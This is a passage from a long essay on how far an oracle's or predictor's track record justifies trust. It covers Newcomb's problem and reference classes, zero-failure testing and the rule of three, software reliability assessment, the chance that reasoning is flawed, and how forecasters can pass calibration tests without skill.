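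Condition (j) concerns whether the record is genuine. It requires the choosers to believe they know the set-up and the value of R, on evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of a mistake. Condition (k) concerns whether the record applies to the person choosing. It requires that nothing else they know should rationally change their probability that the prediction is right, given the choice they make. For example, that probability should not depend on where they live, whether they have a headache, which box they felt drawn to at first or any clever argument they have just thought of.

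Neal's predictor groups people by ordinary facts, such as their education or height, and learns how often each group takes one box. It must first watch people who believe they are facing a real predictor, so Neal has it deceive the early participants, for instance by bribing others to testify to its accuracy. Once it has enough data, it becomes accurate, and later participants can have genuine evidence of this.

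This makes condition (j) hard to meet for anyone who knows the method. The early participants also heard convincing testimony, and it was false. A later participant needs evidence that the early ones could not have had, but Neal says only that "some guarantees of authenticity" might overcome the suspicion. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about Ahmed's 2014 book, has the same weakness. It suggests that many people would give more than 80% credence to an experimenter's account of a staged Newcomb problem, though the other participants they had watched might be paid actors. That is far above the 0.5005 needed for the theories to conflict, but it shows only that people can be persuaded, not that they have good grounds for their belief.

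### The philosophy student

Neal's main example for condition (k) comes from a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), in which an oracle called Cassandra predicts contestants' choices with 99% accuracy. The first contestant, a single working parent, takes one box and wins $1 million. Cassandra has asked the second contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant's choice. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

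The story was meant to favour taking one box. Neal replies that the student could have worked out before choosing that the box was empty. She knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and that Cassandra knew nothing about her except that she was a philosophy student. Cassandra had therefore almost certainly predicted that she would take both boxes, and that prediction would be wrong if she took one. The 99% figure was correct for contestants in general but was not the right probability for her.

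Neal then changes the story so that the student has only just started her course, after a career in military intelligence, and has no idea what other philosophy students think. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence of what most of them do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may think that her past makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting the few who are former intelligence officers.

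This is the reference-class problem. The student belongs to many classes, and Cassandra may have a different accuracy in each. People in a narrower class resemble the student more closely, but the class contains fewer past cases, and the class of people exactly like her contains none. She can't determine from the 99% figure which class to use.

One of Neal's numerical examples shows how far the figures can differ. Four-fifths of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% do. The predictor always puts the million in the box for people in the smaller group. For people in the larger group, it does so at random 13.9% of the time, which makes it equally accurate for both choices. The results for 1,000 people are as follows.

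| Group | Take one box | Take both | Million in the box | Right about those who take one | Right about those who take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (800 people) | 40 | 760 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| Smaller (200 people) | 110 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 31% | 77% | 77% |

Someone who has no idea which group she is in should trust the 77%. If she learns that she is in the larger group, and knows the predictor's procedure, she should put the chance of finding the million at 13.9% whatever she chooses. Both figures are correct given what she knows at the time. The predictor is as accurate as before, but she now knows something that separates her case from the average.

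Neal also considers what people should believe if they know something about themselves that the predictor ignores. In one set of calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and the choosers start with no idea how any group tends to choose. If half the population shares a trait, people with it should still give the predictor a 70% chance of being right about them. If only a fifth of people share it, they should lower the figure to about 56%, and everyone else should raise it to about 73%. The overall record comes mostly from people without the trait, so it is better evidence about them than about people who have it.

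If the choosers don't know how common their traits are, and have no reason to think them rarer than the alternatives, the figure returns to 70%. Neal concludes that a predictor could satisfy condition (k) by keeping its groups secret or choosing groups that people know little about. This answers Bermúdez, at least for moderate accuracy, but the choosers can rely on the average only because the predictor has withheld the information they would need to judge whether they should.

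### Why 99.99% leaves less room for exceptions than 90%

Neal remarks that a chooser can dismiss a 90% record more easily than a 99.99% one. With a 90% record, she may suspect that she has some characteristic, shared by less than a tenth of people, that makes the predictor's success with others irrelevant to her. With a 99.99% record, she would find it harder to believe that she belongs to a special 0.01%.

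If the predictor is wrong about a share e of all people, its error rate within a group that makes up a share g of them is at most e/g, because the group cannot contain more errors than the whole population does.

| Overall accuracy | Highest possible error rate in a group of 10% | Highest possible error rate in a group of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |
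| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% |

If one person in ten is left-handed, a predictor with 90% accuracy could be wrong about every left-handed person. A predictor with 99.99% accuracy must be right about at least 99.9% of them. It could be wrong about half the people in a group only if the group made up no more than one in 5,000 of the people it predicts.

Everyone belongs to some group that small, because a long enough list of facts describes only one person, so belonging to one is no reason to expect an error. The odds that the 90% predictor is wrong about a randomly chosen person are 1 to 9. A trait nine times as common among the people it gets wrong as among those it gets right would make the odds even. For the 99.99% predictor, the trait would have to be 9,999 times as common. An unusual childhood or an original argument is unlikely to be that strongly associated with error.

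The arithmetic assumes that people like the chooser were among those the predictor was tested on, in their usual proportion. If nobody in the record had ever heard of Newcomb's problem, even 99.99% accuracy would put no limit on the error rate among people who had studied it for years.

### Whether near-perfect prediction requires simulation

Neal doubts that sorting people into groups could produce 99.99% accuracy. Someone's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To predict such choices, he argues, the predictor would have to measure her brain in great detail and then simulate her thoughts and the room she is sitting in.

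Such a simulation would undermine the premise in a new way. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of the chooser would be conscious and have the same thoughts as she does. She therefore couldn't tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would determine what went into the box. Neal says this could be taken to breach condition (j), which would make a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor impossible. He argues that if the simulation is allowed, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box.

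He is not confident that such a simulation is possible. It is far beyond present technology, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state. A rougher copy might be enough, but he suspects that some people would quite often choose differently from their simulations. A computer program would be much easier to predict, because another computer could run an exact copy of it first, but he treats that as a different problem.

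Neal's examples suggest that predicting every undecided person would take something like a simulation. They don't show that a 99.99% record would require one, because that depends on how many people are undecided. If only two people in 10,000 were undecided, a predictor could guess at random about those two and expect one error. Philosophers who have defended the same answer in print for decades may be almost this predictable to anyone who has read their work. But they would know their own work too, so they could work out what was in the box, like the student in the original story. Neal's argument is therefore stronger for Newcomb's problem, where the choosers must not be able to guess the prediction, than for near-perfect prediction of human choices in general.

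A predictor could also observe a choice in advance without a computer simulation. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes running the procedure on two successive days, with the chooser's memory of the first day blocked, and filling the box according to her first choice. The blogger doesn't know whether anyone can block memories this way. Even if it worked, the accuracy would depend on how consistent she was. If she had a 1% chance each day of departing from her usual choice, the two days would agree only about 98% of the time. For 99.99% agreement, her daily chance of departing from it would have to be about one in 20,000. She also couldn't tell which day it was, so she would have much the same doubt as someone who might be a simulation.

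### What the predictor must know that the chooser doesn't

Neal's conditions concern the predictor's accuracy. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, shows that the better choice depends on how much more the chooser thinks the predictor knows about her decision than she knows herself. In his version, the predictor estimates the probability that she will take one box and, with that probability, puts the million in the box. She believes that it shares her starting assumptions and has all her information, and possibly more.

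Let p be her own probability that she will take one box, and σ² the variance of the predictor's estimate, as she sees it. The variance measures how far she expects the estimate to differ from p. Hoang proves that taking one box gives her the higher expected reward, in the evidential sense, exactly when

1,000 / 1,000,000 ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p))

The right-hand side is her probability of finding the million if she takes one box, minus her probability of finding it if she takes both. Suppose p is 0.5. If she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does, its estimate will also be 0.5, so the variance is 0 and her choice gives her no information about the box. If she expects an estimate of either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, the variance is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 0.04. Her probability of finding the million is then 52% if she takes one box and 48% if she takes both. If the predictor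 is always certain and always right, the probabilities are 100% and 0%.

High accuracy alone is therefore not enough. Suppose she is already 99.99% sure that she will take one box, and the predictor has only the information she has. It will put the million in the box with probability 99.99%, and its prediction will match her choice about 99.98% of the time, but only because she is easy to predict. If she takes both boxes after all, she should still be 99.99% sure of finding the million.

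Hoang gives two examples of outsiders who might know more about a decision than whoever is making it. Large institutions hire outside auditors to find out how they make their own decisions, and a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students may have become very good at guessing what the next one will say. But Hoang's proof requires the predictor to have all of the chooser's information, and neither the auditors nor the philosopher has all of it. The student knows about her headache and her years in military intelligence, and the philosopher may not. Hoang expects the general lesson to hold when each side knows things the other doesn't, but does not prove it.

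### Forecasts about other matters

Hoang's proof rests on a result that applies to any forecast. If a source is honest, starts from the same assumptions as its listeners and knows everything they know, they should adopt whatever probability it states. The city's inhabitants could do this if they were sure that the oracle had all their information. But if they have noticed that the wells are unusually low and don't know whether the oracle has taken this into account, they can't adopt its figure automatically. The chooser is in the same position if she knows something about herself that the predictor may have ignored.

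An overall accuracy figure supports a single forecast only if that forecast is typical of the record. The limit on errors within a group of people also applies to a group of forecasts. If the oracle has made ten errors in 10,000 forecasts, and 1,000 of the forecasts were earthquake announcements, at least 99% of those announcements came true. If it has never announced an earthquake before, the record sets no limit on the error rate for such announcements. The same reasoning applies to narrower classes, such as announcements about cities on this fault or announcements made nine days ahead.

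The forecast for 14 March will differ from past forecasts in some way, if only because nobody has ever made one for this city on this date. The inhabitants need to ask whether any of the differences is likely to affect the oracle's accuracy. The date probably won't. It would be more worrying if all the successful forecasts concerned regions full of seismometers and their own city had none. If the oracle can't tell them whether it relies on seismometers, they could look for past forecasts about other places without them. The fewer they find, the less evidence the other successes provide about their own city.

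## How much a run of correct forecasts proves

Suppose the inhabitants of the city have the oracle's complete record, have checked every outcome themselves and have found no errors. They still have to decide how much the record proves. Even an oracle that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making a hundred correct forecasts in a row.

### The rule of three

Let p be the oracle's error rate, and assume for now that every forecast has the same chance of being wrong, whatever happened to the others. The probability of n correct forecasts in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the inhabitants need a record so long that an oracle with that error rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing it. The length they need is

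n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. So n forecasts without an error put the error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that an oracle is wrong less than once in a thousand forecasts takes 2,995 forecasts without an error, or about eight years of daily forecasts. For less than once in a million, it takes about three million forecasts, or 8,200 years.

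Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* to plan tests of software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Ruling out an error rate of 5% requires the software to recognize about 60 under-age customers without a mistake, while ruling out 0.5% requires about 600 and 0.2% about 1,500. They treat these numbers as a rule of thumb, because real software is more likely to misjudge some customers than others.

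The 95% is how often an oracle that isn't near-perfect would fail the test, not the probability that the oracle is near-perfect. If 1,000 oracles with an error rate of exactly one in a thousand each made 2,995 forecasts, about 50 would have perfect records.

Good oracles can also fail the test. One that is wrong once in 10,000 forecasts, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995. The inhabitants could decide beforehand to accept one error, but they would then need about 4,740 forecasts for the same confidence. This oracle would pass the longer test 92% of the time.

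### Laplace's rule of succession

To get a probability for the next forecast, the inhabitants have to start from some view of how good the oracle might be. Laplace assumed that every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand. An oracle with accuracy q gets n forecasts right in a row with probability qⁿ, and the average of qⁿ over all values of q is 1/(n + 1). For n + 1 forecasts in a row, the average is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability that the next forecast will be right after n correct ones:

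(n + 1) / (n + 2)

By this rule, 998 correct forecasts are enough for 99.9% confidence in the next one, a third as many as the rule of three requires. Fewer are needed because 99.9% is now only the oracle's expected accuracy, averaged over all the error rates it might still have. Under Laplace's assumption, there is still a 37% chance after those 998 forecasts that the oracle's error rate is above one in a thousand. For a single decision about 14 March, only the average matters. Someone who will rely on the oracle for years should also worry about the higher error rates, because after a flawless run of any length, the chance of another equally long one is only about 50%.

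Laplace's assumption is hard to defend for oracles. It gives an untested oracle one chance in a thousand of being near-perfect, and the same chance of being wrong more than 99.9% of the time. People who have seen many self-declared oracles fail may think the chance of near-perfection should be lower, while an astronomer who knows that the oracle calculates eclipses from the orbits of the Earth and Moon will think it should be far higher.

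### Ruling out luck and ruling out a fairly good oracle

It takes very little evidence to rule out luck. Suppose the oracle answers seven yes-or-no questions correctly, each with even odds beforehand. An oracle that is right 99.9% of the time does this with probability 0.999⁷, or 99.3%, and a guesser does it with probability 1/128. The likelihood ratio is about 127, so the seven answers favour the oracle over the guesser by 127 to 1. Even if the inhabitants thought at first that the odds were a million to one against the oracle, thirty correct answers would make them about 99.9% sure that it was not a guesser. (They would need more if they had picked it out of a crowd because of its success, since about eight in every 1,000 guessers get all seven questions right.)

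It takes far more evidence to show that the oracle is right 99.9% of the time rather than 99%. Each correct forecast now multiplies the odds by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes 509 correct forecasts in a row. Each error divides the odds by ten, because a 99% oracle errs ten times as often. Making up for one error takes another 255 correct forecasts. A 99.9% oracle will occasionally err, so it needs about 680 forecasts on average to reach 100 to 1. Reaching the same odds that an oracle is 99.99% accurate rather than 99.9% takes 5,115 correct forecasts in a row, about ten times as many as the 509 needed above.

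Forecasts that state probabilities can be even harder to compare. Metaculus simulated forecasters answering the same questions, with one always stating the true probability and the others distorting it by varying amounts. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. The true probabilities in this simulation were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so chance decided many of the outcomes. Chance has less influence on the nearly settled events that a near-perfect oracle forecasts, but showing that the oracle is near-perfect requires detecting a much smaller difference in accuracy.

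A correct answer is also stronger evidence when the question is harder. If a rival would have got it right with probability q, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the forecaster is a 99.9% oracle rather than the rival by 0.999/q.

| Chance that the rival is right | Example | Likelihood ratio of one correct answer | Correct answers needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | guessing a date within the year | 365 | 1 |
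| 1 in 2 | guessing at even odds | 2.0 | 7 |
| 9 in 10 | a fair forecaster | 1.11 | 45 |
| 99 in 100 | a good forecaster | 1.009 | 509 |

Correct answers to very easy questions can count against the oracle. The man who says "no earthquake" every morning is right on every quiet day. If the oracle gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days, each quiet day it forecasts correctly shifts the odds very slightly towards the man. One earthquake that the oracle correctly announces outweighs all these shifts, because the man never announces any. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues similarly keep very young and very old customers out of their tests, because the software would almost certainly classify them correctly, which would inflate its measured performance.

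The most important forecasts are the hardest to test because the events they predict are rare. If earthquakes strike a city once in 10,000 days, the oracle can correctly announce one there about every 27 years. Collecting 2,995 correct announcements would take 82,000 years, or 82 years if 1,000 cities pooled their records and the oracle were equally good in all of them. A more realistic record might contain ten earthquake announcements, all correct. From that record we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of such announcements are false. By Laplace's rule, the next one has a 92% chance of being true. That is more than enough for inhabitants who should leave whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%. Those who face the winter march over the mountains should leave only if the risk exceeds 99.5%, which by Laplace's rule takes 198 correct announcements.

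### Extreme reliability in safety engineering

Engineers faced the same difficulty when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. One common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

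Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

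They found one exception, for systems that handle few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than they run in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, software that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing, but software that handles one input a day needs only about 16 months. An oracle that makes one forecast a day handles few enough inputs, but nobody can speed up its test, because a forecast nine days ahead can't be checked for nine days.

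Correcting the software after each failure does not solve the problem. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so fixing each later one makes less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. If the oracle's makers correct it whenever it is wrong, its most common errors will probably also disappear first, and those that remain may be too rare to show up in any record.

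Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably hard and another version is more likely to fail too. Butler and Finelli add that tests can't rule out such joint failures at extreme levels of reliability. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.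 People who consult three oracles that always agree could wrongly conclude the same about the oracles.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that most of the confidence in extreme reliability has to come from what people know before the test. Suppose people want to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. They would need to have given it nearly even odds before the test. For bridges or engines, this prior confidence can come from well-understood theory, small changes to trusted designs, and building the product to withstand more stress than it will meet. Software offers less of this support because it fails on unexpected combinations of events rather than under excessive load, and an oracle that can't explain how it works offers even less.

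All of this concerns extreme reliability. Testing can establish levels that engineers consider modest, including that of a near-perfect oracle, which is wrong at most once in a thousand forecasts. One safety system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) puts the number of tests needed to show this with 99% confidence at between 10,000 and 100,000. Testers could show within weeks that an oracle answering hundreds of everyday questions a day is near-perfect on such questions. Testing becomes infeasible again when people need an error rate much lower than one in a thousand, or when the questions concern events as rare as earthquakes.

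### How much one error can cost

Few people can say exactly what their prior beliefs are, which is a serious problem because those beliefs matter so much. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety engineering, people state only the beliefs they have evidence for. For example, they might be 90% sure that the oracle never makes errors, but have no idea how often it makes them if it does. An analyst then applies Bayes' rule to every complete set of prior beliefs that fits those statements and reports the lowest resulting probability.

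In this example, the lowest probability that the next forecast is correct starts at 90%, because the oracle might always be wrong if it isn't infallible. Each correct forecast makes very high error rates less plausible, and after about 40 correct forecasts the lowest probability reaches 99.9%. If the oracle then makes a single error, this probability drops to zero and stays there, however many correct forecasts follow. The error proves that the oracle isn't infallible, and the inhabitants have said nothing about how accurate it is in that case, so their statements still allow someone to believe that its error rate is arbitrarily close to 100%.

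Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that a less drastic version of this result holds for more detailed beliefs. Suppose the inhabitants give one probability that the oracle's error rate is below one in 10,000, another that it is between one in 10,000 and one in 500, and a third that it is higher. As long as the oracle makes no errors, the lowest probability these beliefs allow for the next forecast being correct can rise above 99.9%. After one error it can never rise above 99.8%, however many successes follow. This is because someone who accepts all three probabilities could still put all the belief in the lowest band on an error rate of exactly zero, which the error refutes, and all the belief in the middle band on one in 500. Further successes can rule out higher error rates, but they cannot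 bring that person's estimate below one in 500.

Salako and Muhammad argue that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs allow, though the result may seem far too harsh on an oracle with one error in a million forecasts. The inhabitants can avoid the ceiling if they have evidence for a more detailed belief, such as a definite probability that the error rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 2,000. But people who trust an oracle only because it has never been wrong may have no grounds for any particular level of confidence after its first mistake.

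Even without errors, an assessor with vaguer prior beliefs can need many more successes to reach the same confidence. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants about 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 tasks. If the assessor uses Laplace's assumption that every error rate is equally likely, this takes 4,602 successes and no failures. If the assessor specifies only the probability that the error rate falls in each of three bands, using the same probabilities as under Laplace's assumption, it can take 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

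### When a thousand forecasts are not a thousand tests

So far, each forecast has had a separate chance of being wrong, but many of an oracle's forecasts may fail for the same reason. Suppose it has made 1,000 correct forecasts in 20 groups of 50, and each group rests on a single assumption, such as that a certain volcano will stay quiet that year. If an assumption is false, all 50 forecasts in its group are wrong. The record then contains only 20 independent tests, which show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 14%. With 1,000 independent tests, that limit would be 0.3%. If all 1,000 forecasts rest on the same assumption, they count as only one test.

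Salako and Zhao studied this problem with a model in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous forecast was wrong. In the extreme case, the forecasts are either all right or all wrong. An oracle with an error rate of p then has a probability of 1 − p of being right every time, however many forecasts it makes, so successes after the first provide no further evidence of its accuracy.

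People usually don't know whether forecasts are linked in this way, so Salako and Zhao used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how confident someone with small doubts about it could be. In one example, people gave a 5% probability to successes and errors coming in clusters. As the software's successes accumulated, the lowest confidence they could justify rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

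A simpler example shows how success can reduce confidence. Suppose the inhabitants are 95% sure that the oracle makes independent errors, averaging one in every 10,000 forecasts. The other 5% is for the possibility that it relies on a pattern that has held without exception so far but will soon break, after which every forecast will be wrong. After 1,000 correct forecasts, they should still be 94.5% sure of the first hypothesis. After 10,000 they should be 87.5% sure, and after 50,000 only 11%, because an oracle with that error rate would almost certainly have made a mistake by then, while one relying on an unbroken pattern would not.

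The decline depends on the inhabitants giving no weight to a third possibility, that the oracle never errs. Preliminary results by Salako and Zhao suggest that assessors who allow for faultless software lose far less confidence. But a record may be flawless only because the questions were all easy, or because whoever marked the answers missed the errors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some situations a flawless record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. One reason may be that an isolated error, followed by more successes, shows that the markers can recognize an error and that the oracle's errors don't all come together.

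A related problem is that the oracle's makers may alter it, or the world may change in a way its method can't handle. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault in a program may introduce a much worse one, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Salako and Zhao's model can't represent such changes either, because it assumes that the overall error rate stays the same. A longer run of earlier successes doesn't rule out that the oracle's method has since stopped working, so this possibility limits confidence in a surprising forecast, just as the possibility of a forged record does.

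### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

An oracle that explains its forecasts may claim more than any record could show. For instance, it might present a calculation that puts the chance of an earthquake on 14 March at 99.9999%. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that people shouldn't simply adopt such a number, because it is only the probability of the event if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

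P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe will happen if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

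The estimate of one flaw in a thousand arguments is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of retractions in medical journals, which suggests that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

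Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into three kinds. First, the background theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. Second, the theory may be adequate but the model built on it may be too narrow. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Third, someone may make a mistake in the calculations. The probability that the argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate if the theory is, times the probability that the calculations are correct.

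Their main case is the safety of particle accelerators. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument needed about 30 steps. With one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. Part of the evidence was that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion still held. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a far more extreme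 claim by the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who in a talk at Oxford put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate that is already close to zero, because there is almost no room below it. They make this point in reply to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the report's estimate. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers estimates close to 100%. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

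### Where very high confidence is justified

Confidence can sometimes exceed 99.9% despite the possibility of a flaw in the reasoning. The holder of one ticket in a ten-million-ticket lottery can be almost 99.99999% sure of losing. There is surely a greater than one in ten million chance that something is wrong with this reasoning, perhaps because someone has rigged the draw. But a rigged draw would almost always favour somebody else, so the ticket-holder would probably still lose. Ord and colleagues mention Yudkowsky's remark that if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, they couldn't run lotteries.

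A flaw therefore matters most when a forecast goes against the base rate. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the oracle's reasoning is flawed, in which case the probability of an earthquake on a given day is the usual one in 10,000. If the oracle puts the risk for a day at one in a million, the possible flaw raises it only to about 1.1 in a million. If the oracle predicts an earthquake with 99.9999% confidence, the possible flaw lowers the probability to about 99.9%.

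Independent arguments can reduce the danger further. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, so natural cosmic-ray collisions would already have revealed any danger. The study also calculated that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each of three arguments had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But people can make related mistakes when they write several arguments, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so the true chance would probably be higher.

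Very large records can also justify high confidence. Before a major failure in January 1990, Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes out of service per year, or working more than 99.999% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini point out that people know about such reliability because very many copies of a system are in use. Evidence of this kind can help verify an oracle that answers the same kind of question in thousands of places, but not one that makes a single forecast about a single city.

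For rare disasters, Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same method also predicts smaller, more common ones. Small earthquakes are far more frequent than destructive ones, so an oracle known to use the same method for both could build a long, relevant record within a few years.

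## Forecasters who pass a test without knowing anything

The calculations so far assume that an oracle's record reflects its skill. But a forecaster who knows how people will score the record can choose forecasts to suit the scoring method.

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will eventually pass a calibration test, whatever those probabilities are. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass too. By choosing his forecasts partly at random, he can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first version.

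### How to be calibrated about anything

The random choice is essential. Without it, an opponent, the rainmaker, who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method could work out each forecast in advance, then send rain whenever it is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. Every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points. This strategy no longer works if the forecaster picks between two forecasts at random and the rainmaker must choose the weather before learning which one was picked.

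Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a very simple method. Suppose the forecaster announces only multiples of 10%. For each of these figures he keeps track of a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number that should have followed. If it rained on 15 of the 20 days when he said 60%, there should have been 12 rainy days, so the gap is +3 and the figure has been too low. Each day he does the following:

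1. If any figure has a gap of exactly zero, he announces it.
2. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring figures, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one. There is always such a pair, because 0% can only have been too low and 100% can only have been too high.
3. He picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

Suppose 60% has a gap of +3, 70% has a gap of −3 (11 rainy days out of 20, when there should have been 14), and no figure has a gap of zero. The forecaster tosses a fair coin. If it rains, saying 60% widens that figure's gap by 0.4, while saying 70% narrows the other gap by 0.3. If it stays dry, saying 60% narrows the gap by 0.6, while saying 70% widens it by 0.7. In both cases the two gaps together grow by only 0.05 on average, so the rainmaker can do hardly any damage. The next five days might go like this:

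| Day | Gap at 60% | Gap at 70% | Chance of saying 60% | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | −3.0 | 50% | 60% | rain |
| 2 | +3.4 | −3.0 | 47% | 70% | dry |
| 3 | +3.4 | −3.7 | 52% | 60% | dry |
| 4 | +2.8 | −3.7 | 57% | 70% | rain |
| 5 | +2.8 | −3.4 | 55% | 60% | dry |
| 6 | +2.2 | −3.4 | 61% | | |

At the start, the two gaps came to 6 days out of 40, an average error of 15 percentage points. Five days later they came to 5.6 days out of 45, or about 12 points. The forecaster was a little lucky here, but he doesn't need luck in the long run. Foster and Hart prove that with a slight variant of his method, which divides each gap by the number of times he has used that figure, the average error eventually falls to at most half the distance between neighbouring figures. That is 5 points if he uses multiples of 10%, and half a point if he uses multiples of 1%.

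The forecaster never looks at the sky. Foster and Hart call the method "backcasting" because each forecast only repairs the record of earlier ones. They suggest that it is unsurprising that calibration is common, since it is so easy to achieve. For example, the American website FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance to 107,962 events, of which 9% happened. Foster and Hart don't claim that such forecasters use their method, and they note that people also judge forecasters by stricter measures such as the Brier score.

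Forbidding forecasters to randomize would not solve the problem. The rainmaker's trick depends on a test that treats 49.9% and 50% as unrelated forecasts. If the tester instead pools nearby forecasts smoothly, an uninformed forecaster can pass without randomizing, even if the rainmaker hears each forecast before deciding on the weather.

### The minimax argument

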